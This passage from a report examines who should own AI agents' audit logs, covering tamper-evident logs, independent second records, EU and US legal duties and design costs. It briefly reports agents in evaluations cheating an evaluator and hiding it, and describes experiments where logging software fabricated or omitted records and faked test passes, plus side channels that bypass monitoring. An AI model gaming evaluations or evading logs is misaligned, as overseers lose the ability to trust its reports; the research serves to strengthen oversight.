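To prove that record 3 is in the log, the keeper supplies the record along with H(4) and H(1,2). The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with H(4) to get H(3,4), and combines that with H(1,2) to compute the root. If the computed root matches the one in the checkpoint, record 3 was in the log.

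A proof for a log of four records needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for 4 million records, just under 2²², therefore needs 22 hashes, which take up 704 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach compared a 3-kilobyte proof from their prototype with the 800 megabytes that a hash chain might need.

The main benefit for the manufacturer is confidentiality, because it can prove to the supplier that a particular approval was in the log without revealing the other records, which include competitors' prices. It should mix a secret random value into each record before hashing it. Otherwise, the supplier could hash likely prices until one matched the neighbouring record's hash in the proof.

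Tamper-evident logs can also allow deletion. Crosby and Wallach describe a log that drops old events under an agreed rule and can prove it dropped no others. In Mih's design, the log normally holds only hashes of the records, so the manufacturer could erase the text of an employee's prompt from its separate storage and leave the log intact.

### A valid log can be incomplete

Hash chains, Merkle trees and checkpoints protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the records since they entered the log. They can't show that the log is complete, because neither they nor signatures can reveal an event that the software never logged. If the orchestration layer never records the manager's approval, for example, the next record links to the one before and the chain has no visible gap.

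Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with Aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to Aider's orchestration layer and made the layer write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, the layer left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

Records can also be incomplete when no one is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply, asked for a single call and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, model replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. If the purchasing agent's software worked this way, an auditor might never learn that the agent had tried to place three orders at once.

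Dai and colleagues also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log, but in each case the framework itself wrote it. An AI model did most of the examination and had to quote the relevant code for each verdict. A model from another company also found no framework that met this standard.

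Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record. Researchers made one change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and human volunteers which records had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. The volunteers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Cruder alterations would be easier to catch, since the researchers had refined these until a strong model could not pick them out even with the original alongside.

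### A second record that the agent cannot write

Comparing the log with a record that has a different author reveals omissions. Suppose the purchasing agent's signed log for March lists 212 orders and its hash chain is valid. The purchasing system, which the agent can't edit, issued 213 receipts to the agent's account. The extra receipt is for 400 valves on 18 March.

The receipt proves that the purchasing system accepted an order, but not who placed it. The agent may have found a way around its logging, the software may have dropped the entry, or an employee may have used the agent's account. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. The manufacturer would need to give the agent its own account before receipts could be used to trace orders to the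 agent.

The receipt also has to include the details that matter, such as the quantity. If it shows only an order number, it will match the agent's log even when the agent recorded 400 valves and the system ordered 4,000. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each service record the request as it arrives, whatever the agent reports having sent. Under this proposal, the user, the agent and the service each produce their own records, linked by a shared identifier.

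Dai and colleagues measured how much a second record helps. They logged the traffic between the orchestration layer and the model, the programs the agent started, and the files it changed. The orchestration layer could not write to this second record. Software then compared the two records to find entries missing from either one.

In a test whose rules the researchers fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 untouched records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 untouched records under the exceptions the researchers had set beforehand. Adding exceptions later reduced that number to one, so a company that adopts the method should expect to spend some time adjusting it to its own software.

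It also matters where the second record comes from. In another experiment, a program changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the log of model traffic, so the log showed passes too. The record of the programs the agent had run showed the failures in all 11 runs where there were any to hide. Similarly, if the manufacturer's order tool returned "order accepted" after a failure, the model provider's copy would repeat the error, and only the purchasing system could show that there was no order.

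These experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and in the test with 84 untouched records, the agents could reach the network only through the logger. A purchasing agent with access to an unmonitored email account could place an order that appears in neither record. Shah and Kathrotia also leave the problem of such side channels unsolved.

The agent is poorly suited to write either record. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that agents in OpenAI's evaluations in 2026 cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Even without intent to deceive, a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so Shah and Kathrotia have the orchestration layer's code write the records and keep them where the agent can't modify them. Their design doesn't address an operator who can rewrite the storage.

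### What evidence common claims need

Companies often make claims about their agents that nobody could check, such as "our agent is safe". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proposes that a claim should specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The manufacturer might claim that in March a manager approved every order above the agent's spending limit, under version 3 of its purchasing policy. It would name the purchasing system's list of orders and the approval system's log as evidence.

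A claim that every order over the limit was approved is easier to disprove than to support. One order over the limit disproves it if the approval log is complete and contains no approval for that order. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that no order is missing, which can't come only from the agent or the team that runs it. If the approval log for one afternoon is lost, the auditor should call the affected orders undecidable, because they may well have been approved.

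Zhao and colleagues apply this approach to six common claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one we documented | Run records that identify the model, tool definitions and controls in force | Whether the model's documentation covers those controls |
| Every external action is logged | A comparison in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
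| A person approves every external transmission | An approval from a separate authorisation server that covers the exact action and was valid at the time | What the person understood |
| The agent follows our policy | The policy in force, with independent records of actions and approvals | Compliance with rules that require judgement, such as "disclose no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, and a record the agent does not write | Events that no second record covers |
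| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | The version tested, and results for each data source against a trivial method | Whether the result applies to a new deployment |

If a vendor advertises tamper-proof logs, a buyer could use this table to ask who holds the checkpoints and which record the agent doesn't write.

Zhao and colleagues prove that support is impossible without such independent evidence, but their proof assumes that independent systems record accurately and that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. The Hearsay experiments show that software can both omit and invent actions. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical case and have not tested it on real agents.

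One of the standards they examine is an IETF draft on how agents should prove their identity and obtain permission. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues wrote the original version, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), which an IETF working group replaced in September with a draft called AIMS (AI Identity Management System).

The July text from the IETF (2026) requires tamper-evident audit logs that contain at least:

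- the agent's verified identity
- the person or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource it used
- the action it requested and whether the system allowed it
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- the risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission or other corrective step, and the cause

The manufacturer could record all of this and still not know how many valves its agent had ordered. Zhao and colleagues point out that the list includes the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. The draft also lets each company set its own retention periods.

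The draft is stricter about approvals. If the purchasing manager clicks "approve" in the agent's own interface, the click alone doesn't authorise the order. The agent must link the click to a permission from the authorisation server, a separate system that decides what the agent may do, so the evidence of the approval doesn't depend on the agent's software. Zhao and colleagues go further and want every company to name a second system to record each type of consequential action. The draft does not require this, and as a work in progress it creates no legal duties.

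### Which owners need an outside witness

A company needs a witness for its log when the log supports its own side of a dispute. It can use the log to fix bugs or control costs without one, since it would gain nothing by deceiving itself. A log that counts against its keeper is also fairly convincing without a witness. If the manufacturer's records show that its manager approved 4,000 valves, the supplier has little reason to ask for more proof.

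| Keeper of the log | When its own log is not enough | Possible witness |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | It denies that its model made an error or that its staff read a customer's data | The deployer's copy of the model calls, or a cloud company's record of key use |
| Hosted platform vendor | It denies that its software repeated or lost an action | The model provider's copy of the calls, or receipts from the system that carried out the action |
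| Security or observability vendor | It denies that it missed an attack or lost records | The deployer's count of the records it sent, or another company's log |
| Deployer | It denies that an employee approved an action or that its own tool was faulty | The other party's receipts, or the model provider's copy of the calls |

A security vendor's log is the easiest to trust without outside confirmation, because the vendor usually has no stake in whether the model or the order tool failed. But when the question is whether the vendor's own monitoring worked, someone else needs to confirm the log. Model providers' records are harder to trust on their own, even when the providers offer customers extra ones. For example, Anthropic's own tools produce its log of staff access.

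Model providers can nevertheless supply good evidence to support a deployer's records. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of 708 model calls and found that every one matched their own log exactly. The deployer can't alter those copies, but under zero data retention the provider doesn't keep any. It could store a hash of each call instead of the readable text. In a dispute, an auditor could then check the deployer's copy of the text against the hash.

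Any record used to check the agent's log must also be outside the control of the person or company under suspicion. The manufacturer's purchasing system can reveal a faulty agent or a dishonest purchasing manager, but the company's directors control both that system and the agent's log. So in a dispute with the supplier, the supplier's order confirmation is better evidence. A company that buys the model, the hosted platform and the monitoring from one vendor has the same problem, because that vendor controls all three logs.

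Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a low-overhead way to create outside copies, in which two agents send each other their audit records over the connection they already use. The manufacturer and the supplier would then each hold the other's account of the order. If the manufacturer later changed "4,000 valves" to "400 valves" in its own log, the supplier would still have the original.

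## What laws and responsibility frameworks ask of each party

The supplier can keep its own copy of the order but can't make the manufacturer or the model provider keep theirs, though the law sometimes can. Several European Union laws determine which records a company must keep, how long it may keep them and when it must hand them over. Industry groups and governments have also published voluntary frameworks that divide this work among the parties.

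### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires logging only for high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Buying valves is not on that list, so the purchasing agent is probably exempt. An agent that sorted job applications for the same manufacturer would probably be covered.

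*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people notice risks and substantial changes, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, the Act prescribes no format or specific fields. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

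The hiring agent's provider therefore has to work out which events matter. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that recording the usual technical events, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, is not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from confusion over who should do or check what. A log might show that a recruiter confirmed the agent's rejection of an applicant, but not whether she had opened the application. That would be a serious gap in an investigation. However, Article 12 doesn't yet apply, so regulators have not had to decide whether it requires more than the usual technical events.

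The Act divides the work as follows:

| Duty for a high-risk system | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Build in the ability to log (Article 12) | Provider |
| Explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs (Article 13) | Provider |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Article 19) | Provider, for logs under its control |
| Give authorities access to logs on a reasoned request (Article 21) | Provider, for logs under its control |
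| Monitor the system and report serious incidents (Article 26(5)) | Deployer, which informs the provider first |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Article 26(6)) | Deployer, for logs under its control |

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The omnibus did not change the wording of the three logging articles.

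Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A manufacturer that introduced its hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore run it without a statutory log until it made a significant design change. The exemption doesn't specify whether switching to a new model counts as a significant change, which matters because companies replace models often.

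### What "under their control" means

activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* contain the same condition. Providers and deployers have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The duty therefore follows custody.

If the hiring agent runs on the manufacturer's servers and writes its logs there, the manufacturer has to keep them. If a vendor hosts the agent and stores the logs in its own systems, the vendor has to keep them, and the manufacturer may have nothing to keep. If the vendor writes the logs to the manufacturer's cloud account and also keeps a copy, both companies have to keep them.

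The articles don't define control, and some cases are unclear. For example, a company that never downloaded its records from OpenAI's Compliance Logs Platform could argue that it never controlled them. A regulator might well disagree, since otherwise companies could avoid the duty by leaving their records where they are. When an observability vendor stores logs on the manufacturer's instructions, the manufacturer probably still controls them, because it can order the vendor to return or delete them.

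The condition gives a deployer that does not want the evidence a reason to leave the logs with its vendor. If an applicant complained, the deployer could then truthfully say that it had no log.

### When the deployer is also the provider

The AI Act's term "provider" covers more than model providers. According to the definitions published by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of its models, but a manufacturer that builds and uses a hiring agent based on one of them is both the provider and the deployer of that agent, so it has both sets of logging duties.

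Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company also becomes the provider of a system it didn't build if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the manufacturer bought a general office agent and set it to sort job applications, the manufacturer would take on the provider's duties.

The original provider would then have to supply documentation, disclose known failures and give technical access for testing. But it can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so vendors have a reason to include that restriction in their terms.

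The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July changes added AI models to the list of parts and made breaches punishable by fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

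Suppliers of free open-source tools don't need such an agreement, but suppliers of general-purpose models do, even if the models are open. A manufacturer could therefore use an open-source agent framework without a contract with its maker. It is less clear how a company that publishes an open model is supposed to reach an agreement with everyone who downloads it.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, notes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the EU AI Act. The agreement required by Article 25 may well have to cover logs, since a provider can't monitor its system without them, but the article doesn't mention them.

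### Personal data in a trace

The valve order contains personal data, including the planner's name, the purchasing manager's approval and the email address of the supplier's sales representative. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore applies, even though the AI Act's logging duties probably don't. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

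The manufacturer is the controller of its purchasing records, and a vendor that only stores and searches them is a processor. Their contract must limit the vendor to the manufacturer's documented instructions and require it to delete or return the data when the service ends. If the planner asks for a copy of her data, the manufacturer must respond and the vendor must help it do so.

A company's role depends on what it does, even if the contract describes it differently. A security vendor that used the manufacturer's traces to improve a product for other customers would have its own purpose, and would probably be a controller for that work. The same could be true of a model provider that searches prompts for misuse under its own policies.

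The roles are harder to separate when the customer stores the data. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the manufacturer holds the data and the key, but Anthropic decides that the data must be kept for 30 days and what Anthropic's software looks for in it. A data-protection authority could reasonably treat the two companies as joint controllers for the monitoring. The companies would then have to agree which of them answers requests from people whose data is monitored.

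The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, which conflicts with the advice to record everything in case of a dispute. For high-risk systems, datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. That minimum does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise, and a company that wants to keep personal data for five years needs a reason to keep it beyond the first six months.

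The purchasing agent has no such baseline, so the manufacturer has to justify the whole retention period. It could keep the approval and the order for as long as the supplier could sue over them, and delete the planner's prompts after a few weeks. If the planner left the company and asked it to erase her data, the manufacturer could refuse to erase records that it needed to defend a legal claim or that another law required it to keep. It would have more trouble justifying an archive of everything she had asked the agent.

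### Moving records to another vendor

The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to switch providers and take their data with them. A hosted agent platform or observability service would normally count as a cloud service, but a library running on the manufacturer's own servers would not, nor would most consulting work. It is debatable whether a connection to a model counts on its own.

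Suppose the manufacturer gives its observability vendor notice on 1 March. The contract can't require more than two months' notice, so the move begins by 1 May. The vendor normally has 30 days, until 31 May, to complete it, and must then let the manufacturer retrieve its data for at least another 30 days, until 30 June. If the vendor can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, the vendor can't charge for the switch itself.

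The right covers data that the customer put into the service or generated by using it, including metadata, so it should cover two years of traces. It excludes the vendor's trade secrets, so a vendor could try to withhold, for example, the risk scores that its software attached to each trace. The contract must list what the vendor will withhold. Some custom-built services are exempt from parts of these rules. Even if the manufacturer uses the law to get its old traces, the new vendor's software may not be able to read their format.

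The Data Act also covers unfair contract terms between businesses. If one company imposes a term that stops the other from getting a copy of data it supplied or generated, during the contract or within a reasonable time afterwards, the law presumes the term is unfair. An unfair term does not bind the company it was imposed on. This may help a small customer that had to accept a large vendor's standard terms, although the customer would have to be willing to dispute the term.

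### Withheld evidence in product liability cases

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if the victim can't prove negligence. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, but exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

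Suppose an agent controls the boiler in a private home, sets the water too hot and scalds a resident. The case might go as follows:

1. The resident presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. At her request, the court orders the agent's maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, such as the trace for that morning. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
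3. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. The maker can try to rebut the presumption with other evidence.

A maker that withholds a bad log therefore risks losing on whether the product was defective. A maker that never kept the log has nothing to disclose, but a court can still presume a defect if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the resident shows that a defect is likely. According to the directive's introduction, leaving out a legally required logging function can lead to the same presumption.

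Component makers can be liable too, so the resident might also sue the model provider. If the agent's maker held only the model's encrypted reasoning, it could hand that over, but the court couldn't read it. The provider, which has the key, might have to disclose more.

Victims normally have three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A model provider that deletes prompts after 30 days could therefore have no record when a claim arrives, and even six months of logs could be too short.

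The directive would not help in the valve dispute. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. A supplier that wants 480,000 euros from another company has to rely on contract law and national rules of evidence. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems in fault-based claims.

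### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A lawsuit against a company that holds logs can affect customers who have no part in the dispute. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. They worried that OpenAI was deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

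The order covered consumer accounts, the Team plan for small businesses and customers who used OpenAI's API without zero data retention. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but now had to keep them indefinitely, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

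The order would have required OpenAI to preserve the purchasing agent's outputs, including any that mentioned the contract price of 120 euros per valve, if the manufacturer had run the agent through OpenAI's API on standard terms. It did not cover enterprise customers' logs.

The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after OpenAI and the publishers reached an agreement that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to retain what it had already saved and keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

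The publishers then asked for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI's ordinary records. OpenAI argued that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case, but Wang ordered the company to hand them over with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. The judges considered it sufficient protection to remove those details and limit who could read the sample.

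The case supports deployers that want their vendors to hold less data. But a court can order deployers to preserve records too, so the case doesn't show that they would be safe holding the logs themselves. In US federal courts, a party has to produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", which generally includes documents it has a legal right to get from a vendor. A contract that gives the manufacturer a copy of its vendor's logs would therefore also make those logs easier for the manufacturer's opponents to obtain.

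### Record-keeping at brokers

Financial firms have dealt with outside record keepers for decades. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. They must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or erase, or in a system that keeps a full history of changes and can recreate the original.

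Under an SEC rule, a broker may have another company store its records, but the broker remains responsible for them. The rule addresses ownership directly by requiring the storage company to give the SEC a written undertaking that the records are the broker's property. In the traditional version of the undertaking, the company also promises to surrender the records to the broker on request and to let the SEC examine them. A newer version for cloud services instead relies on the broker having independent access to the records, and the cloud company promises not to obstruct the SEC.

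If a broker's agent emailed a client about a trade, the email would clearly be a business communication, but it is less clear whether the agent's exchanges with its model would count as one. Brokers have good reason to be careful, because the SEC has fined financial firms more than $2 billion since 2021 for failing to keep business messages that employees sent through personal apps.

In the EU, investment firms have to keep electronic communications about client orders for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. The AI Act lets financial institutions store the logs of high-risk systems with the records that financial law already requires. A bank may therefore keep some agent logs much longer than the six months the Act requires.

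### How voluntary frameworks divide the work

In May 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose founders include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, published a more detailed allocation of responsibilities, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework*. It divides an AI system into components, each of which should have exactly one accountable party. This is meant to prevent the common dispute in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud company blames the customer and the developers blame the model.

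CoSAI asks for agent telemetry that covers the agent's identity, its tool calls with their parameters, its reasoning if available, messages between agents, human overrides and the agent's attempts to exceed its limits. This telemetry would include the purchasing agent's request for 400 valves, which OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out. The deployer's governance staff decide whether agent logs fall under a retention schedule, and the platform provider has to supply the retention controls.

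But CoSAI doesn't follow its own principle for telemetry. Its table of evidence places agent telemetry in the application layer and names two accountable parties for that layer, the application developer and the "agentic provider", which supplies the framework or platform. Each could then blame the other for a missing log.

Accountability for the agent's behaviour also depends on how independently it acts. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable when the purchasing manager has to approve an order, but splits accountability between the developer and the agentic provider when the agent can place a smaller order alone. The maker of a library that runs on the manufacturer's own servers could therefore share accountability for a small order it had no way to observe, but not for the 48,000-euro order. CoSAI recommends accountability clauses in contracts with agentic providers only for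 the most autonomous agents.

CoSAI's examples of the minimum evidence to request from vendors are also weaker than its telemetry list. They include model documentation, security reports and descriptions of override mechanisms, but no logs of the customer's own runs. A manufacturer that copied the examples into its contracts could end up with no record of what its agent did on the vendor's platform.

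Guidance on managing agents accompanied the broader consensus on AI safety that researchers, AI companies and government bodies reached in Singapore in May 2026. Under its auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. Agent developers build the logging, including a way for users to inspect the agent's actions. Deployers configure it, protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, the operator of the orchestration layer must keep the audit trail coherent.

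That last rule works better than CoSAI's shared accountability because it gives the job to the company that can do it. That company is the manufacturer for a library and usually the platform vendor for a hosted agent. But under the guidance on auditability, model providers have no task of their own, and agent developers should record reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. A developer that uses a commercial model often gets only a summary of that reasoning, or nothing.

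| Question | AI Act, for high-risk systems | CoSAI | Singapore consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the recording? | Provider of the system | Application developer and agentic provider, as joint holders of the evidence | Agent developer builds it; deployer configures it |
| How long must the log last? | At least six months | Deployer decides | No period given |
| Must it include details such as a quantity? | Only if relevant to the Act's purposes | Yes | Yes |
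| Must it include the model's reasoning? | Not mentioned | Yes, if available; the evidence rules for supervised agents drop that condition | Yes |

Singapore's own government framework puts more weight on the deployer. The Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework says organisations remain accountable for their agents, and advises them to divide duties clearly among their own staff and with outside suppliers. It calls for each agent to have an identity, so that a company can track what the agent did and who is responsible for it. It suggests prioritising the monitoring of high-risk actions, such as database changes and financial transactions, which would include the purchasing agent's orders.

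None of these frameworks is binding. CoSAI leaves penalties and compensation to laws and contracts, and advises companies to cover them at each point where one supplier's responsibility ends and another's begins.

### What contracts have to settle

The manufacturer could comply with every law that applies to its purchasing agent and still be unable to prove who approved 4,000 valves. It would have to deal with the remaining questions in its contracts:

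| What the rules leave open | A clause that would settle it |
|---|---|
| What belongs in the log | A list of fields, including the quantity, the price and the approval |
| Who keeps it when several companies could | One named keeper, and a period long enough to cover likely claims |
| Whether the other party can get a copy | A right to export it within a fixed number of days |
| What happens to scheduled deletion during a dispute | Either party can stop it by giving notice |
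| What happens when a court demands the log from a vendor | The vendor warns the customer first, where the law allows |
| What happens if the log is missing | The other party's record stands unless the keeper can disprove it |

The last clause would apply something like the Product Liability Directive's presumption to disputes between companies. If the platform vendor had promised to log approvals and couldn't produce the one for the valve order, the manufacturer's account would prevail unless the vendor had other evidence. This would give the vendor a financial reason to keep its log complete.

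Large vendors will be reluctant to accept such a clause, and a small manufacturer can rarely change a large vendor's standard terms. The AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to publish free model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. If those terms covered logs, companies could use them for ordinary agents too, but vendors would not have to agree to them.

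## How the choice of owner shapes system design and cost

A vendor can hand over the record of an approval only if some part of the system logged the approval and someone paid to store the record. Whether those things happen depends on who owns the telemetry.

### The purchasing agent under five designs

In all five designs, the model provider receives the text of the model calls, and the manufacturer's approval system keeps the purchasing manager's name. A year later, her name alone won't settle a dispute with the supplier. Someone will also need telemetry to show that she approved the disputed order and not an earlier one, and that the agent had told her how many valves the order covered.

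It also matters who could have stopped the order. The order tool started in the same second the model finished its request, so only a party that controlled a step between the model and the purchasing system could have blocked the order. An outside monitor had a better chance during the 24-minute wait for the manager, but orders below the spending limit have no such wait.

If the model provider owns the telemetry, a manufacturer whose agent places orders builds no telemetry system of its own. It relies on the provider's copy of the prompts and responses, which usually expires after 30 days. The provider can refuse a model call, but it can't stop an order after returning the model's request to place it.

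A hosted platform can do more, because it runs the orchestration layer and can refuse to run the order tool. If the platform goes down, the agent and the recording both stop, so no orders go unrecorded. But since 14 September 2026, LangChain, whose LangSmith service can host agents as well as trace them, has kept new traces in its cloud for at most 180 days. Those traces would be gone if a question arose a year later.

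How long an observability vendor keeps traces depends on the product. According to Langfuse's *Pricing*, customers on its Pro plan can read three years of traces. Datadog's *Agent Observability* offers at most 90 days. Datadog keeps metrics for 15 months, so the manufacturer could look up how many errors its agents made last March, but not who approved an order.

A manufacturer that owns its AI agents' telemetry can block an order itself and change vendors without losing its telemetry history. However, nobody else has the full trace if the manufacturer's storage fails, and a supplier has to rely on the manufacturer's account of what the trace contains.

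In the divided design, the manufacturer stores the full trace and a security vendor receives the spans without their text. The provider's software scans the model calls in the manufacturer's storage, and the accountants hold checkpoints of the log. This design has more connections and contracts to maintain, but most failures affect only one function.

| Design | Where capture happens | Where the data go | Who can stop the order in time | What is lost if the owner fails or is replaced | Who can answer "who approved this order?" a year later |
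|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-owned | Provider's servers | Model calls go to the provider | Provider, until it returns the request to order | The only record of the model calls | Normally nobody |
| Platform-owned | Hosted orchestration layer | The whole run passes through the platform, which keeps the trace | Platform, before the tool runs | The running agent and any history not yet exported | Platform, if it keeps traces that long; LangSmith's cloud does not |
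| Vendor-owned | Gateway, or the manufacturer's own software | Spans go to the vendor | Vendor, if it runs a gateway; otherwise it can only raise an alarm during the wait | Alerts and any history not yet exported; perhaps the agent's connection too, with a gateway | Manufacturer, through Langfuse Pro but not through Datadog |
| Enterprise-owned | Manufacturer's orchestration layer and purchasing system | Spans go to the manufacturer's storage | Manufacturer | The only full trace | Manufacturer, without outside proof |
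| Divided | The same places, plus the model traffic that the provider's software scans | Full trace to the manufacturer; spans without text to the vendor; checkpoints to the accountants | Manufacturer; the provider can also refuse model calls | One function, such as alerts; the full trace if the manufacturer's storage fails | Manufacturer, with checkpoints to show that nobody changed the log |

These answers assume that someone set the system to record the approval.

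### Gateway or built-in instrumentation

A gateway makes it easier to cover every program. To use Snowflake's gateway, a program needs a new address and a credential but no tracing code, so an uninstrumented scheduled script appears in the same table as a coding agent.

The manufacturer can stop most programs from bypassing the gateway by giving the model provider's key only to the gateway. If an agent calls the provider directly, the call fails because the agent has no valid key. An employee could still bypass the gateway with a personal account.

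The purchasing agent also needs built-in instrumentation, because a gateway misses the work between calls. The gateway could still reveal a model call that the agent's own software did not record. A gateway alone is probably enough for an agent that only drafts emails.

### Joining separate logs

Each system involved in the valve order gives it a different number. An investigator can move from one log to another only if somebody has stored those numbers together:

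| Identifier | Who issues it | What an investigator can find with it |
|---|---|---|
| Run ID | Orchestration layer | The full trace |
| Message ID | Model provider | The provider's copy of one model call, and any notice that its staff read it |
| Approval ID | Approval system | The manager's name, the quantity she saw and how often the agent used the approval |
| Order number | Purchasing system | The quantity ordered and the invoice |
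| Confirmation number | Supplier | The supplier's copy of the order |

The orchestration layer can record each identifier with the run ID as the identifier arrives. Anthropic returns a message ID with every response and advises customers to log it with the application, user or conversation behind the request. Snowflake attaches a request identifier to each charge, so a customer can trace an unexpected cost to the call that caused it.

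Matching records by time is a poor substitute at scale. A company whose agents make 2 million model calls a day averages 23 a second, and more during working hours, so a timestamp accurate to the second would leave an investigator with dozens of possible matches.

Companies usually keep business records longer than traces. If the purchasing system stores the run ID and approval ID with each order, the company can still show which approval the order used, even after the trace expires.

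### Redaction before export

Companies often remove sensitive text from traces before a vendor receives them. Langfuse lets customers mask data inside their own software. Datadog says its customers can filter spans before sending them, and that it also scans the spans it receives for sensitive data. This scan limits who can read the data, but Datadog already has it by then.

Early redaction protects confidentiality better but can destroy evidence. If a rule deletes every email address, an analyst can't tell from the trace that the agent sent an order to the wrong supplier. Replacing each address with a consistent code would at least let the analyst see that today's order went to a different address from last month's.

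The safest order is to write the full trace to the manufacturer's own storage first, then redact only the vendor's copy. If the redaction rule removes too much by mistake, the vendor loses some information but the manufacturer still has the original.

### The cost of 4 million spans a day

Suppose the manufacturer expands to 2,000 agents. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- Each agent makes 50 runs a day, with 40 spans per run.
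- A span takes up 50 KB, which is plausible only if it includes full text.
- Half the spans are model calls, close to the purchasing run's eight out of fifteen.
- A month has 30 days, and the company pays list prices.

The agents then produce 100,000 runs and 4 million spans a day. That is 200 GB a day, or 36 TB over 180 days.

AWS's *Amazon S3* lists storage in searchable tables at $0.0265 per GB per month in its Oregon region. Once the archive reaches 36 TB, storage costs $954 a month. Writing and organising the data adds just under $50, based on the file sizes in AWS's example, for a total of about $1,000.

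Observability platforms charge for different things. Arize's *AI observability pricing* describes Braintrust as charging by gigabyte and evaluation score, Datadog by model call, and Arize's own service by span and gigabyte. Langfuse counts every trace, step and score, while LangSmith counts runs and users. For this company, assuming no evaluation scores and five LangSmith users, the monthly bills would be roughly:

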